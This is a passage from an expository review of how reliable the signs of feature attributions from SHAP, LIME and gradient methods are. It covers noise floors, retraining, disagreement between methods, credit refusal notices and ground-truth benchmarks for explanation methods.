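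The table gives the median change in the score for age, divided by the noise floor of the same method.

| Age bins | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal shares | 17.0 | 1.2 |
| 5, equal shares | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10, equal shares | 2.4 | 0.1 |

KernelSHAP's change exceeded its noise floor in all six conditions, but LIME's did in only two. When Patel divided each score by the total size of all scores in the explanation, LIME's change remained above the floor in only one condition. LIME's scores moved in all six conditions, so without the noise floor a researcher might have reported that binning affected LIME in every one.

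A ratio below 1 means that someone comparing two ordinary LIME runs could not distinguish the effect of binning from noise. Binning may still affect LIME, because Patel used the same random samples with and without the bins, which cancels much of the sampling noise, whereas the noise floor compares different samples.

KernelSHAP's high ratios also call for caution. Patel describes reseeding the choice of feature sets, but apparently kept the same 40 background rows. KernelSHAP's noise floor was only about 0.0004 in predicted probability, which would be surprisingly low if the rows had changed too. The effect of ten bins was about 0.001, and it might well fall below the noise floor if the background rows were also redrawn, as they were in the experiments by Hwang and colleagues.

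Patel measured absolute changes in the score for age and ranked features by absolute value, and he did not count signs either. The rankings hardly changed. Their median correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.979 in every condition, and the median overlap of the top three features was complete. The R² of LIME's linear model, its usual measure of local fit, also did not help detect the change, since its median stayed between 0.543 and 0.545.

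The model's decisions were similarly stable, with at most 5.8% of predictions changing class. But depending on the bins, between 45% and 94% of people kept their predicted class while their SHAP score for age changed by an amount larger than 95% of the changes due to noise. Checking that a new encoding preserves the predictions therefore doesn't show that it preserves the explanations.

Patel also proves that, for a fixed model, KernelSHAP gives the same scores whether the binning step is put in front of the model or applied to the explained person and the background rows. Binning changes only age, so it can happen before or after KernelSHAP fills in absent features from the background rows without changing the result. The new encoding therefore changes both the explained input and the reference.

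This could reverse a sign in the earlier illustration, where predicted risk rises by 0.02 per year of age. Suppose the background is four people aged 25, 35, 40 and 52. Their average age is 38, so a 40-year-old's age scores +0.04. Patel's three equal-width bins replace every age below about 41 with 29.2, and every age from about 41 to about 66 with 53.5. The background average is then 35.3 and the 40-year-old's age is 29.2, so her score becomes −0.12.

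In Patel's experiment, the same bins changed the SHAP score for age by a median of 0.02. A change of that size can reverse a sign only if the original score is within 0.02 of zero, and he does not report how many people had such scores.

Patel builds on *SHAP-based Explanations Are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) by Hwang, Bell and colleagues. According to his summary, they showed that ordinary choices such as binning age can shift SHAP importance, both when the model is retrained on the new encoding and when it stays fixed. They warned that someone could exploit this to make a discriminatory model look neutral. Patel mainly adds the noise floor and the comparison with LIME on the same predictions.

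### Retraining the model

Companies also retrain their models, which can change the explanations for reasons unrelated to the explanation method. Hwang and colleagues compared the two sources of change by varying either the training seed or the background seed. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than new background rows did on the two small data sets, but new background rows had the larger effect on the two large ones.

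Caraker and colleagues report unstable attributions across retrained models in 68% of 77 public data sets. Their "flip rate", however, refers to two features swapping places in a global ranking, not to sign changes.

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) comes closest to counting reversed directions. Bensmail trained neural networks to distinguish tumours from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes. She split the patients into training and test sets in 100 different ways, trained 100 networks for each split that differed only in their random seed, and computed SHAP scores for each network.

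Most networks produced scores that pointed in the same direction, but a few produced reversed scores. Bensmail measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of scores point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The lowest value was −0.958. In 95 of the 100 splits, at least one pair of networks had a negative similarity. In 79 splits, a clustering algorithm separated out a small group, averaging 3.1 of the 100 networks. If the scores in such a group point in the opposite direction from the others, about 6% of pairs of networks have opposing scores. The small group was about as accurate as the majority (98.64% against 98.73%), so the reversed networks could not be identified by their accuracy.

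Unlike sampling noise, these reversals affect large scores as well as small ones. But there are two reasons not to read them as sign changes in local explanations.

Bensmail averaged each network's scores over 200 patients before comparing networks, and an average can change sign even if no individual score does. Suppose a gene scores +10 for patient A and −1 for patient B in one network, and +1 for A and −10 for B in a second. The average is +4.5 in the first network and −4.5 in the second, although neither patient's score changed sign.

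The reversal may also arise because SHAP explained the output for only one class. The networks compute one number for "tumour" and one for "normal", and the probability depends only on the difference between them. Suppose the tumour output is x and the normal output is −x. Subtracting 3x from both gives −2x and −4x. The difference is still 2x, so every probability is unchanged, but a higher x now lowers the tumour output instead of raising it. Bensmail warns that a reversed score need not mean a reversed class preference. LIME, which explained the probability, found no separate group, which fits this interpretation but does not prove it. Explaining the difference between the two outputs would avoid the problem.

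The reversals were also specific to the neural networks. When Bensmail trained gradient-boosted trees with different seeds on the same data, the lowest similarity between any two models was 0.893.

She found much less agreement when she reconstructed a published method for predicting whether tumours resist radiation. She refitted the model on 20 resamples of 915 tumours and computed its SHAP scores for the held-out patients. The mean similarity between signed score lists was 0.018, and 49% of pairs had a negative similarity, as expected for random directions.

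However, this is weak evidence that the models disagree about direction, because SHAP scores nearly cancel when averaged over patients who resemble the background. Suppose a linear model gives a gene a weight of 2 and the gene's background average is 5. If the gene averages 5.1 among the held-out patients, its average SHAP score is +0.2. In another held-out group where the gene averages 4.9, the same model gives it an average score of −0.2.

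Bensmail's comparison of important genes does not have this problem because it ranks genes by their average absolute scores. The top 50 genes from two models overlapped by only 0.108 for the same 40 patients, while the top 50 from a single model overlapped by 0.887 between two different groups of 40. The models differ in which genes they rely on, but we cannot tell how often they give a gene opposite signs for the same patient.

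### What more runs can fix

Averaging several runs reduces sampling noise. For the feature with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02, two averages of five runs disagree in sign about 23% of the time, while two averages of 25 runs disagree about 1% of the time. In one of Hwang and colleagues' experiments, a run over 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per borrower. At that speed, 25 runs would take about four minutes for one borrower but 25 days for all of them.

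An uncertainty interval shows whether there were enough runs to determine the sign of the mean attribution. For n runs with average m and standard deviation s, the usual 95% interval for the mean is m ± t · s/√n, where t is about 2.8 for five runs and 2.1 for 25. If the average is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.02, the interval for five runs is −0.015 to +0.035, which includes zero, while the interval for 25 runs is +0.002 to +0.018, which supports a positive sign.

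This interval describes the average, but 31% of single runs would still be negative. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of scores and ranks over repeated runs because someone who sees only one run needs to know how much single runs vary. They also cite Slack and colleagues (2021), who proposed a Bayesian method for computing uncertainty intervals. If an explanation has many features, some intervals will exclude zero by chance. With 95% intervals, an average of one in 20 features with a true score of zero would appear to have a reliable sign.

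For SHAP, using a larger background has much the same effect as averaging runs. If the software evaluates every feature set, averaging 16 runs with 100 background rows each gives exactly the same scores as one run with all 1,600 rows. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of pairs with different top-three features from 49% to 19%.

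But variation in scores between small backgrounds is noise only if the user wants a comparison with the whole training set. A score may be stable and still be based on a comparison the user didn't want. When Hwang and colleagues replaced random background rows with a summary by K-Means, a clustering algorithm, the explanations became much more stable between runs but often moved further from those based on the full training set. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from those in the full-background explanation in 89% of comparisons when the background came from K-Means, compared with 6% when it consisted of random rows.

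More runs also cannot determine which reference a user should choose. In the age illustration, average background ages of 38 and 45 gave scores of +0.04 and −0.10. With enough runs, the interval around each score will exclude zero. Averaging the two scores gives −0.03, which is the correct score for a mixed background with an average age of 41.5, but the user may not be interested in that comparison. An interval from repeated runs does not account for the choice of reference, so a chart that shows the interval should also identify the background.

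## Comparisons between methods, and what practitioners do when signs conflict

Many data scientists run several explanation methods on the same prediction, and the results can conflict even if each method is stable. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed data scientists about it, measured it on four data sets, and ran an online study of how people choose between conflicting explanations.

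### What data scientists count as disagreement

The 25 interviewees were data scientists at US technology and financial companies, and all used LIME, SHAP or gradient methods in their daily work. In half-hour interviews, 22 said they almost always use several methods to explain a prediction, and 21 said they had often seen some form of disagreement between the methods.

Of the 25 interviewees, 19 (76%) counted opposite signs for a top feature as disagreement, and 18 counted a different order of the top features. Almost none compared the sizes of the scores, because 24 considered them not comparable between methods. The 84% figure for interviewees who had encountered disagreement therefore covers several kinds of it, and Krishna and colleagues do not report how many had encountered opposite signs.

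In one explanation of a loan refusal, bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, and in another it counted against it. One interviewee would trust the model's prediction given the first explanation but not the second. This is a sensible way to use a sign, but it requires knowing which sign is right, and the charts don't show that.

### Four measures of agreement

From the interviews, Krishna and colleagues derived six measures. Four of them compare the k features with the largest absolute scores in each explanation. Each measure counts the features that meet a condition and divides by k:

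- **Feature agreement:** the feature is in both lists.
- **Rank agreement:** it is in both lists at the same position.
- **Sign agreement:** it is in both lists with the same sign.
- **Signed rank agreement:** it is in both lists with the same position and the same sign.

Suppose three methods explain why a model refused a loan, with positive scores counting towards the refusal. These are their top three features:

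| Position | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bankruptcy +0.40 | Bankruptcy −0.35 | Bankruptcy +0.38 |
| 2 | Income −0.30 | Debt +0.25 | Income −0.28 |
| 3 | Debt +0.20 | Income −0.15 | Age −0.22 |

A and B list the same three features, so their feature agreement is 1. Income and debt have the same sign in both, but bankruptcy does not, so sign agreement is ⅔. Only bankruptcy has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is ⅓. Because its sign differs, signed rank agreement is 0.

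A and C also have a sign agreement of ⅔, because debt is missing from C's list, but the features they share have no sign conflicts. Dividing sign agreement by feature agreement gives the fraction of shared features whose signs match, which is ⅔ for A and B and 1 for A and C.

A change in order alone can lower rank agreement even further. If two methods' lists match except that the last feature on one is first on the other, every other feature shifts down by one and rank agreement drops to 0, even if all signs match. Low signed rank agreement is therefore poor evidence that signs conflict.

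### How far the methods agreed

Krishna and colleagues used two tabular data sets: COMPAS (4,937 criminal defendants, 7 features) and German Credit (1,000 loan applicants, 20 features). They trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees on each. They also explained the predictions of a text classifier trained on news sentences from AG News, and those of an image classifier for 1,449 photographs. The six methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They used only LIME and KernelSHAP for the tree models, because trees have no usable gradients. They increased the number of samples until the explanations barely changed, so sampling noise should explain little of the disagreement.

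The clearest figures on signs are for the photographs, where LIME and KernelSHAP scored regions of the image. Sign agreement was 0.92 and feature agreement was 0.95. Dividing the first by the second gives about 0.97, so roughly 3% of the shared top regions had opposite signs. These two methods were more likely to agree than most pairs, because both remove regions and fit a linear model to the outputs.

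For the neural network on COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues describe sign agreement among the top five features as lower than feature agreement. But sign agreement can never be higher than feature agreement, and any two top-five lists drawn from seven features share at least three. Explanations with random orders and signs would average 0.71 for feature agreement, 0.36 for sign agreement and 0.14 for rank agreement. A gap between the measures is therefore not evidence that signs conflict often.

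The rankings differed much more clearly. On COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning that features high in one ranking tended to be low in the other. For the news sentences, rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. For the photographs, the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001.

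On the tabular data, the gradient methods split into two groups. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different groups disagreed strongly. The first group computes slopes, and the second multiplies slopes by the feature's value or its distance from a reference. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models may lead the methods to produce "differently false explanations". That may be part of the cause, but the same split appeared for logistic regression, a simple model for which both groups can give exactly correct answers to different questions.

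### How people choose between explanations

The online study had 25 participants, 13 from academia and 12 from three companies. Each saw five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions and was told to assume that the predicted high risk of reoffending was correct. In 68% of responses, participants thought the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers had picked, for each pair of methods, the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation, so typical pairs might disagree more.

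When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose either explanation or answer "it depends", which they did in 38% of cases. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons were about the method's general merits, such as its theory or how recent it was. Another third were based on intuition about the features, and 23% on the suitability of LIME and SHAP for tabular data. Many participants therefore chose without relying on anything in the explanations themselves. One participant gave the better answer that the choice depends on whether the question is about a comparison with a baseline person or about the model's immediate local behaviour.

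The paper also reports that 86% of responses showed an arbitrary rule or no way to resolve disagreements. This figure comes from only 14 people, who said they had met disagreements in their own work and answered a final question about it. Seven had a personal rule, such as using a favourite method or a well-documented package. Five had no solution, and two used a measure of how faithfully an explanation matches the model.

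These were not random samples. The interviewees were all regular users of these methods, and people who agree to take part in such a study may be unusually interested in its subject. Even random samples of this size would give wide 95% intervals, from about 65% to 94% for the 21 of 25 interviewees and from 60% to 96% for the 12 of 14 participants. The answers are good evidence that disagreement occurs at work and that some experienced users have no principled way to handle it, but they do not establish how common this is among data scientists or how often it involves a sign.

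Prior beliefs also mattered in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis that concludes that educators trusted explanations that matched their beliefs about why students succeed or fail. The educators compared explanations from SHAP, LIME and a third source, which the thesis calls a confounder. For one course, 80% trusted SHAP most. In another comparison, 40% preferred the confounder, 30% preferred SHAP and 30% preferred LIME. These percentages suggest groups of about ten people, so the exact shares mean little. Relying on prior beliefs is risky when signs conflict, because an expert may discard an accurate explanation of a model that has learned the wrong direction for a feature's effect.

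### Training models so that explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, propose to reduce disagreement by changing the model. During training, they reward a neural network for making two explanation methods agree:

loss = (1 − λ) · prediction error − λ · [μ · rank correlation + (1 − μ) · score correlation]

Here λ sets the weight given to agreement, and μ sets the balance between the two correlations. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second λ, presumably by mistake, since training would then reward disagreement.) The two methods are the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

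The rank correlation uses absolute scores, so it cannot detect a sign conflict, yet it has three quarters of the weight in most of the experiments (μ = 0.75). In one of the paper's examples, two explanations have identical absolute scores and a rank correlation of 1.00, but a score correlation of −0.83.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the method on three tabular data sets with six or seven features. On California Housing, they measured how often two methods put a pair of features in the same order. With λ = 0.5, this rate rose from 87% to 96% for the two methods used in training, and from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training. On the Electricity data, all six of Krishna and colleagues' measures improved, including sign agreement, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

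The main objection is that two methods can agree and both be wrong. For example, two methods that ranked features alphabetically would agree perfectly. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for the scores, so they checked for uninformative explanations by adding random features to the data. On the Electricity dataset, LIME placed a random feature among the top five for 11.8% of inputs with ordinary training and 9.1% with consensus training. This is some evidence that consensus training did not make the explanations meaningless, but it does not test whether a useful feature has the right sign.

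Consensus training also produces a different model. It may help a company that has yet to choose a model, but it cannot be used to explain why a model already in use refused a particular customer. It also cannot make every pair of methods agree, because even in a linear model, a feature's slope can have the opposite sign from an attribution that compares the feature's value with its average. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that making networks more linear with weight decay instead hardly improved agreement. They did not test whether people make better judgments with consensus-trained models.

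### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), these notices are meant to discourage discrimination and help applicants improve their applications or correct errors. The federal consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the duty to give accurate reasons remains.

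The official interpretation of the rule, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, but does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. The regulation's sample reasons, as quoted in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), include both "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", which states a direction, and "length of employment", which does not.

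Applicants can usually, but not always, guess the direction. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records in which a short credit history raises the risk of default for people who use less than about 18% of their available credit and lowers it for those who use more. An applicant who uses half of her credit might read "length of credit history" and assume that hers is too short, but in the simulation her long history raises her risk. The researchers built this effect into the data, so it does not show that real lenders' models behave this way.

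Even if a refusal notice omits the sign of each factor, the sign affects which factors are listed, because a factor that helped the applicant is not a reason for refusing her. The CFPB accepts comparisons either with applicants who just passed or with all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 30 points for length of residence, where the average is 28 among those who just passed and 34 among all applicants. She is above the first average and below the second, so her length of residence could be a reason only under the second comparison.

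Sudjianto and Burakov report a similar effect from comparing refused applicants with applicants who just passed. One simulated applicant had a recent serious delinquency and used 53% of her available credit. When she was compared with a broad sample of passing applicants, delinquency contributed most to her refusal. When she was compared with those whose payment histories were more similar to hers, revolving credit (credit cards and similar accounts) contributed most. Averaged over refused applicants, the score for length of credit history was −0.02 against the broad sample and +0.03 against similar applicants. Both averages are very small relative to the mean total gap of about 1.5, and one cannot tell from them how many individual signs changed.

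Applicants may be able to use a reason without understanding the method that produced it. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under EU data protection law, experts found SHAP plots confusing, and two called them possibly misleading. Some still thought the plots would show customers where to inquire further, which could help them contest a decision.

This only works if the notice lists the entries worth checking. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and lists the factors with the largest Shapley values. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high credit use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect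 alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. If the lender had recorded credit use wrongly, correcting that figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

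## Tests in which the right answer is built in

When two methods give a feature opposite signs, comparing them cannot show which one is right. Researchers have therefore built tests whose answer they know in advance. They either train a model on data generated from a rule they chose, or explain a model so simple that they can read the answer from its parameters. These tests give an explanation method a definite score, but the score depends on how the researchers defined the right answer, and for signs that definition often determines which methods pass.

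### Answers from the rule behind the data

Seneca-RC, which Riccardo Guidotti published in 2021, generates data from a polynomial that can include terms such as sines and cosines. According to Rahnama, the method gets the true scores for an input by finding the nearest point on the trained model's decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and taking the derivative of the generating formula at that point.

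The choice of point doesn't matter if the formula is a straight line, because its derivative is the same everywhere, but with a curved formula the choice can reverse the derivative's sign. Suppose an input belongs to the positive class if x₁x₂ is greater than 1, and the model has learned this boundary perfectly. At the input (2, −0.2), raising x₁ lowers the product, because x₂ is negative. The nearest boundary point is about (2.1, 0.5), where raising x₁ increases the product. Seneca-RC's true score for x₁ is therefore about +0.5, while the slope at the input is −0.2, so an explanation that correctly reports the slope at the input would fail the test.

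Seneca-RC also takes the point from the model but the derivative from the formula. If the model has learned a somewhat different boundary from the formula's, the "true" score describes neither the model nor the formula at the input.

Other generators supply an answer that gives little information about direction. Rahnama discusses four data sets from the 2018 paper *Learning to Explain*. In one of them, called orange skin, the positive class becomes more likely as x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² grows. Scores count as correct if they are close to the features' weights in this formula, which are the same for every input. But the slope of x₁² is 2x₁, so when x₁ = −1, raising x₁ slightly lowers the probability, even though its weight is +1. The test can therefore show whether a method finds the four relevant features, but not whether the signs of their scores are right.

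### Who is to blame for a failed test?

A model trained on data from a known rule need not learn that rule. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) give an example with four features, A, B, C and D, in *OpenXAI*, which presents a software framework for testing explanation methods. The labels depend only on A and B, but C is correlated with A, and D with B. A model may rely on C and D and still be very accurate. An explanation that correctly names C and D then fails a test in which the right answer is A and B.

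A test may fail because the explanation is wrong or because the model did not learn the intended rule. Rahnama calls this the blame problem.

Signs have the same problem. In the earlier example of perfectly correlated income and mortgage, a researcher could generate credit scores from x₁ − 0.2x₂ and end up with a model that computes −0.2x₁ + x₂, because the two formulas give every applicant the same score. A method that correctly reported this model's slopes would have both signs marked wrong in a test that used the generating rule as the right answer.

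Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, show how much the model can affect this kind of test. They trained a neural network to detect lung conditions in chest X-rays and explained its predictions with Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image. They compared these explanations with outlines that radiologists had drawn around the affected areas. They then fine-tuned one copy of the network to make its explanations fall inside the outlines, and another to make them fall outside.

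The three networks diagnosed atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) about equally well, with an AUC of 0.83 or 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The hit rate (how often the most strongly highlighted point lay inside the outline) was 0.11 for the original network, 0.58 for the first copy and 0.03 for the second. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the area around the heart), the hit rate ranged from 0.00 to 0.93. The explanation method was the same each time, so a low hit rate alone is weak evidence against Grad-CAM. The experiment concerns location rather than signs, and the fine-tuning set negative scores to zero.

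Agarwal and colleagues try to avoid the blame problem by generating data whose inputs form well-separated clusters, with independent features inside each cluster. For each cluster, a random list of zeros and ones determines which features affect the label, and random weights determine how much. They state a theorem that any accurate model trained on such data will follow the built-in answer.

A model can predict every class correctly and still use a feature that the labeling rule ignores, because accuracy depends only on the predicted class. Suppose the class depends only on whether A is positive, and a model outputs 0.8 + 0.05B when A is positive and 0.2 + 0.05B otherwise. The model predicts every class correctly as long as B stays between −4 and 4, as a standard normal feature almost always does. But raising B always raises the output, so an explanation that gives B a positive score describes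 the model correctly but counts as wrong under the rule. Training is unlikely to produce exactly this model, but high accuracy does not rule it out.

Agarwal and colleagues also name the list of zeros and ones as the true explanation for this data. The list contains no negative numbers, so a researcher would have to use the random weights as well to check signs.

### Weights or additive terms

Reading the right answer from the model itself removes the doubt about what the model has learned. According to Rahnama, OpenXAI does this for logistic regression by using the model's weights as the true attribution scores.

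Rahnama prefers the additive terms, a definition from *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021), of which he is also the first author. The log-odds of a logistic regression are an intercept plus a sum of terms w · x, one per feature, and the paper uses each term as the feature's true score. Rahnama calls these terms model-intrinsic additive scores (MIAS).

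The two definitions give opposite signs whenever a feature's value is negative. This is common because many researchers standardise features to average zero. Suppose the log-odds of getting a loan are 0.8 · income − 0.5 · debt, and an applicant is below average on both.

| | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's standardised value | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| True score by weight | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| True score by additive term | −1.2 | +0.5 |

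A method that reports slopes gets every sign right by the first definition and every sign wrong by the second. The reverse is true of a method that reports w · x, even though both methods describe the model correctly.

OpenXAI's results for a logistic regression on the HELOC credit data (23 features, 1,000 test cases) show how easy such a test is to misread. The first two columns compare an explanation with the true scores, using measures that Krishna and colleagues proposed. The last column is the second divided by the first.

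| Method | Feature agreement | Sign agreement | Shared features with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.910 | 100% |
| Gradient × input | 0.205 | 0.205 | 100% |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.195 | 100% |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.076 | 51% |

SHAP had a low sign agreement, 0.195, only because few of its top features were among those with the largest weights. When a feature was on both lists, its sign was correct to the precision of the table, so the score does not mean that SHAP gets four signs in five wrong. The Adult income data show the same pattern, with a feature agreement of 0.363 and a sign agreement of 0.362 for SHAP.

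The perfect sign agreement may not mean much either. If all feature values lie between 0 and 1, neither w · x nor a SHAP score that uses zero as the reference can have the opposite sign to w. This would explain the last column and mean that the test contained no case in which the signs could differ. With standardised features, gradient × input would have the opposite sign to the weight about half the time.

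The perfect score for integrated gradients is also odd. With a baseline of zero, the standard formula applied to a logistic regression gives attributions with the same signs and order as gradient × input, which scored only 0.205. OpenXAI probably left out the multiplication by each feature's distance from the baseline. If so, the perfect score belongs to a variant of the method whose attributions are slopes.

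### One function with two true signs

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues anticipate the objection that many sets of scores add up to the same log-odds, and reply that the model's parameters give the only decomposition the model uses. But a constant can move between the intercept and a feature's term without changing any prediction, and their own definitions treat that constant differently for different types of model.

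They apply their method to naive Bayes as well as logistic regression. In naive Bayes, a feature's true score is the logarithm of the ratio between the likelihood of its value in the positive class and in the negative class. Suppose the classes are equally common and there is one normally distributed feature, with a mean of 2 in the positive class, a mean of 0 in the negative class, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The feature's score is then 2x − 2, which is also the model's log-odds. A logistic regression with a weight of 2 and an intercept of −2 has the same log-odds, but its score for the feature is only 2x because the −2 belongs to the intercept.

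A naive Bayes classifier and a logistic regression both predict a probability of 27% for x = 0.5, but the feature's true score is −1 for the first model and +1 for the second. No explanation method that uses only a model's outputs can pass both tests, because the outputs are identical.

The same difference probably explains a result that puzzled Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues. They compared LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI) with the additive scores on 20 data sets. LPI replaces one feature with its values from other rows and averages the change in the output. The table shows each method's average rank correlation with the true scores for three ways of rescaling the features before training.

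| Scaling | Model | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised | Logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Min–max | Logistic regression | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Robust | Logistic regression | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Standardised | Naive Bayes | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Min–max | Naive Bayes | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Robust | Naive Bayes | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

For logistic regression, LIME does better than SHAP when the features are standardised, but worse with either of the other scalings. Scaling matters much less for naive Bayes. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues suggest that the explanation methods may rely on hidden assumptions about how features are distributed, but they do not explain why only one type of model is affected.

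A simpler reason is that rescaling changes the true scores for logistic regression. Min–max scaling moves each feature's lowest value to zero, so w · x measures a different quantity. The true scores for naive Bayes stay the same because rescaling affects both likelihoods equally and leaves their ratio unchanged. The explanations for logistic regression may therefore have changed little, even though the true scores they were compared with changed a great deal.

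LPI's lead over SHAP, 0.55 to 0.40, puzzled the researchers. In an additive model, both methods compare a feature's own term with that term's average over the background rows. With the same rows and no sampling error, their scores for a feature are therefore equal in size, so the lead must come from how the researchers ran the methods.

The two methods could even have opposite signs. The printed formula for LPI subtracts the original output from the altered one, so a feature that raised the output gets a negative score. The reported cosine similarities are positive, so the software probably subtracted in the opposite order. The order doesn't affect the study's main measure, the rank correlation, because it uses absolute values.

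### Do readable models escape the blame problem?

Rahnama claims that only tests on readable models avoid the blame problem, because the answer comes directly from the model that the method has to explain. He is right as far as the model is concerned, as an example in Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues' paper shows. They fit a logistic regression to the logical AND of two inputs, which is true only if both are 1. Their model, with an intercept of 0.69 and two weights of 0.422, predicts "true" for all four possible inputs, so it is wrong about three of them. For the input (1, 0), its additive terms are still 0.422 and 0. These terms accurately describe the model even though its predictions are bad, so a researcher can use them to test an explanation of it.

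Rahnama goes further and attributes any remaining inaccuracy to the explanation, but the inaccuracy can have other causes. In the loan example, a correct slope is marked wrong because the test defines the right answer as w · x. In the comparison of LPI and SHAP, the inaccuracy may come from the background rows or the number of samples. Before attributing an error to a method, a researcher has to check that the method is meant to compute the quantity the test measures and that its settings were suitable.

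His other reservation is that success on readable models may not carry over to complex ones. Garreau and von Luxburg give a concrete reason to expect this for LIME. They show that, in an additive model, Tabular LIME's score for a feature depends only on that feature's own term, and is zero if the model ignores the feature. They consider this property desirable, and it helps LIME in any test on a logistic regression. But such a test cannot detect reversals like the fertiliser's, which require an interaction between features.

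More complex readable models would make a harder test. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictions?* (2023) proposes synthetic models in which researchers can control the nonlinearity and the number of interacting features. It also proposes neural networks with a separate subnetwork for each term. When a term contains several features, its total contribution is known, but the test still needs a rule for dividing it among them. In the earlier example of a short credit history and high credit use, the formula includes their joint effect of 4 but doesn't specify each feature's share.

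In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues tested explanations of a neural network that ranks search results. The network has one subnetwork per feature and adds up their outputs, so each subnetwork's output serves as the true score for its feature. They explained documents from 20 queries in a Yahoo data set, using 100 features. For documents ranked second, with 5,000 samples, random scores got 1.93 on their measure of overlap between top features, LIME got 1.94, SHAP got 1.96, and the best of their own LIME variants got 2.46.

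Adding 1 to one subnetwork's output and subtracting 1 from another's leaves every prediction unchanged but can reorder the true scores and reverse their signs. The test is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems that LIME and SHAP capture almost nothing about the model. Unless the researchers first centre the outputs, SHAP can disagree with these scores even if it is computed exactly, because it compares each subnetwork's output with that output's average. The test also checked only which features ranked highest, so it did not measure how often their signs were right.

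Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues see tests on simple models as a sanity check, since a method that fails on a simple task is very unlikely to do well on a complex one. This is sensible if the method fails because it misdescribes the model. But if it fails because it compares a feature with its average while the test compares the feature with zero, the failure is no reason to reject the method for complex models.

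### Measuring the answer on the model

The synthetic framework of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measures the true scores by changing a neural network's inputs, without needing a readable model. It uses artificial data for which the changed inputs are as realistic as the originals.

The image tests use silhouettes of computer-generated birds made up of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. A part's true score is the model's output for the whole bird minus its output without that part. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble ones the model was trained on. The birds' outlines are also turned into time series.

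Their tabular data have three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is positive if

0.5 · sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 · sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 · sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6.

The test uses a neural network trained on these labels. A feature's true score is the network's output for the input minus its output when that feature is one step lower. This score measures what the network does, whether or not it has learned the rule, so the test avoids the blame problem even for an unreadable model. Rahnama's claim that only readable models avoid this problem is therefore too narrow.

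Miró-Nicolau and colleagues mainly use a similarity measure that compares an explanation's score for each feature with the true score and adds up the smaller of the two. A perfect match gives 1. On the tabular data, the gradient reached a similarity of 0.980, LORE (a method based on decision rules) 0.784, integrated gradients 0.642, DeepLIFT 0.636, KernelSHAP 0.601 and LIME 0.560. The best results on the other data were 0.380 for the silhouettes and 0.522 for the time series.

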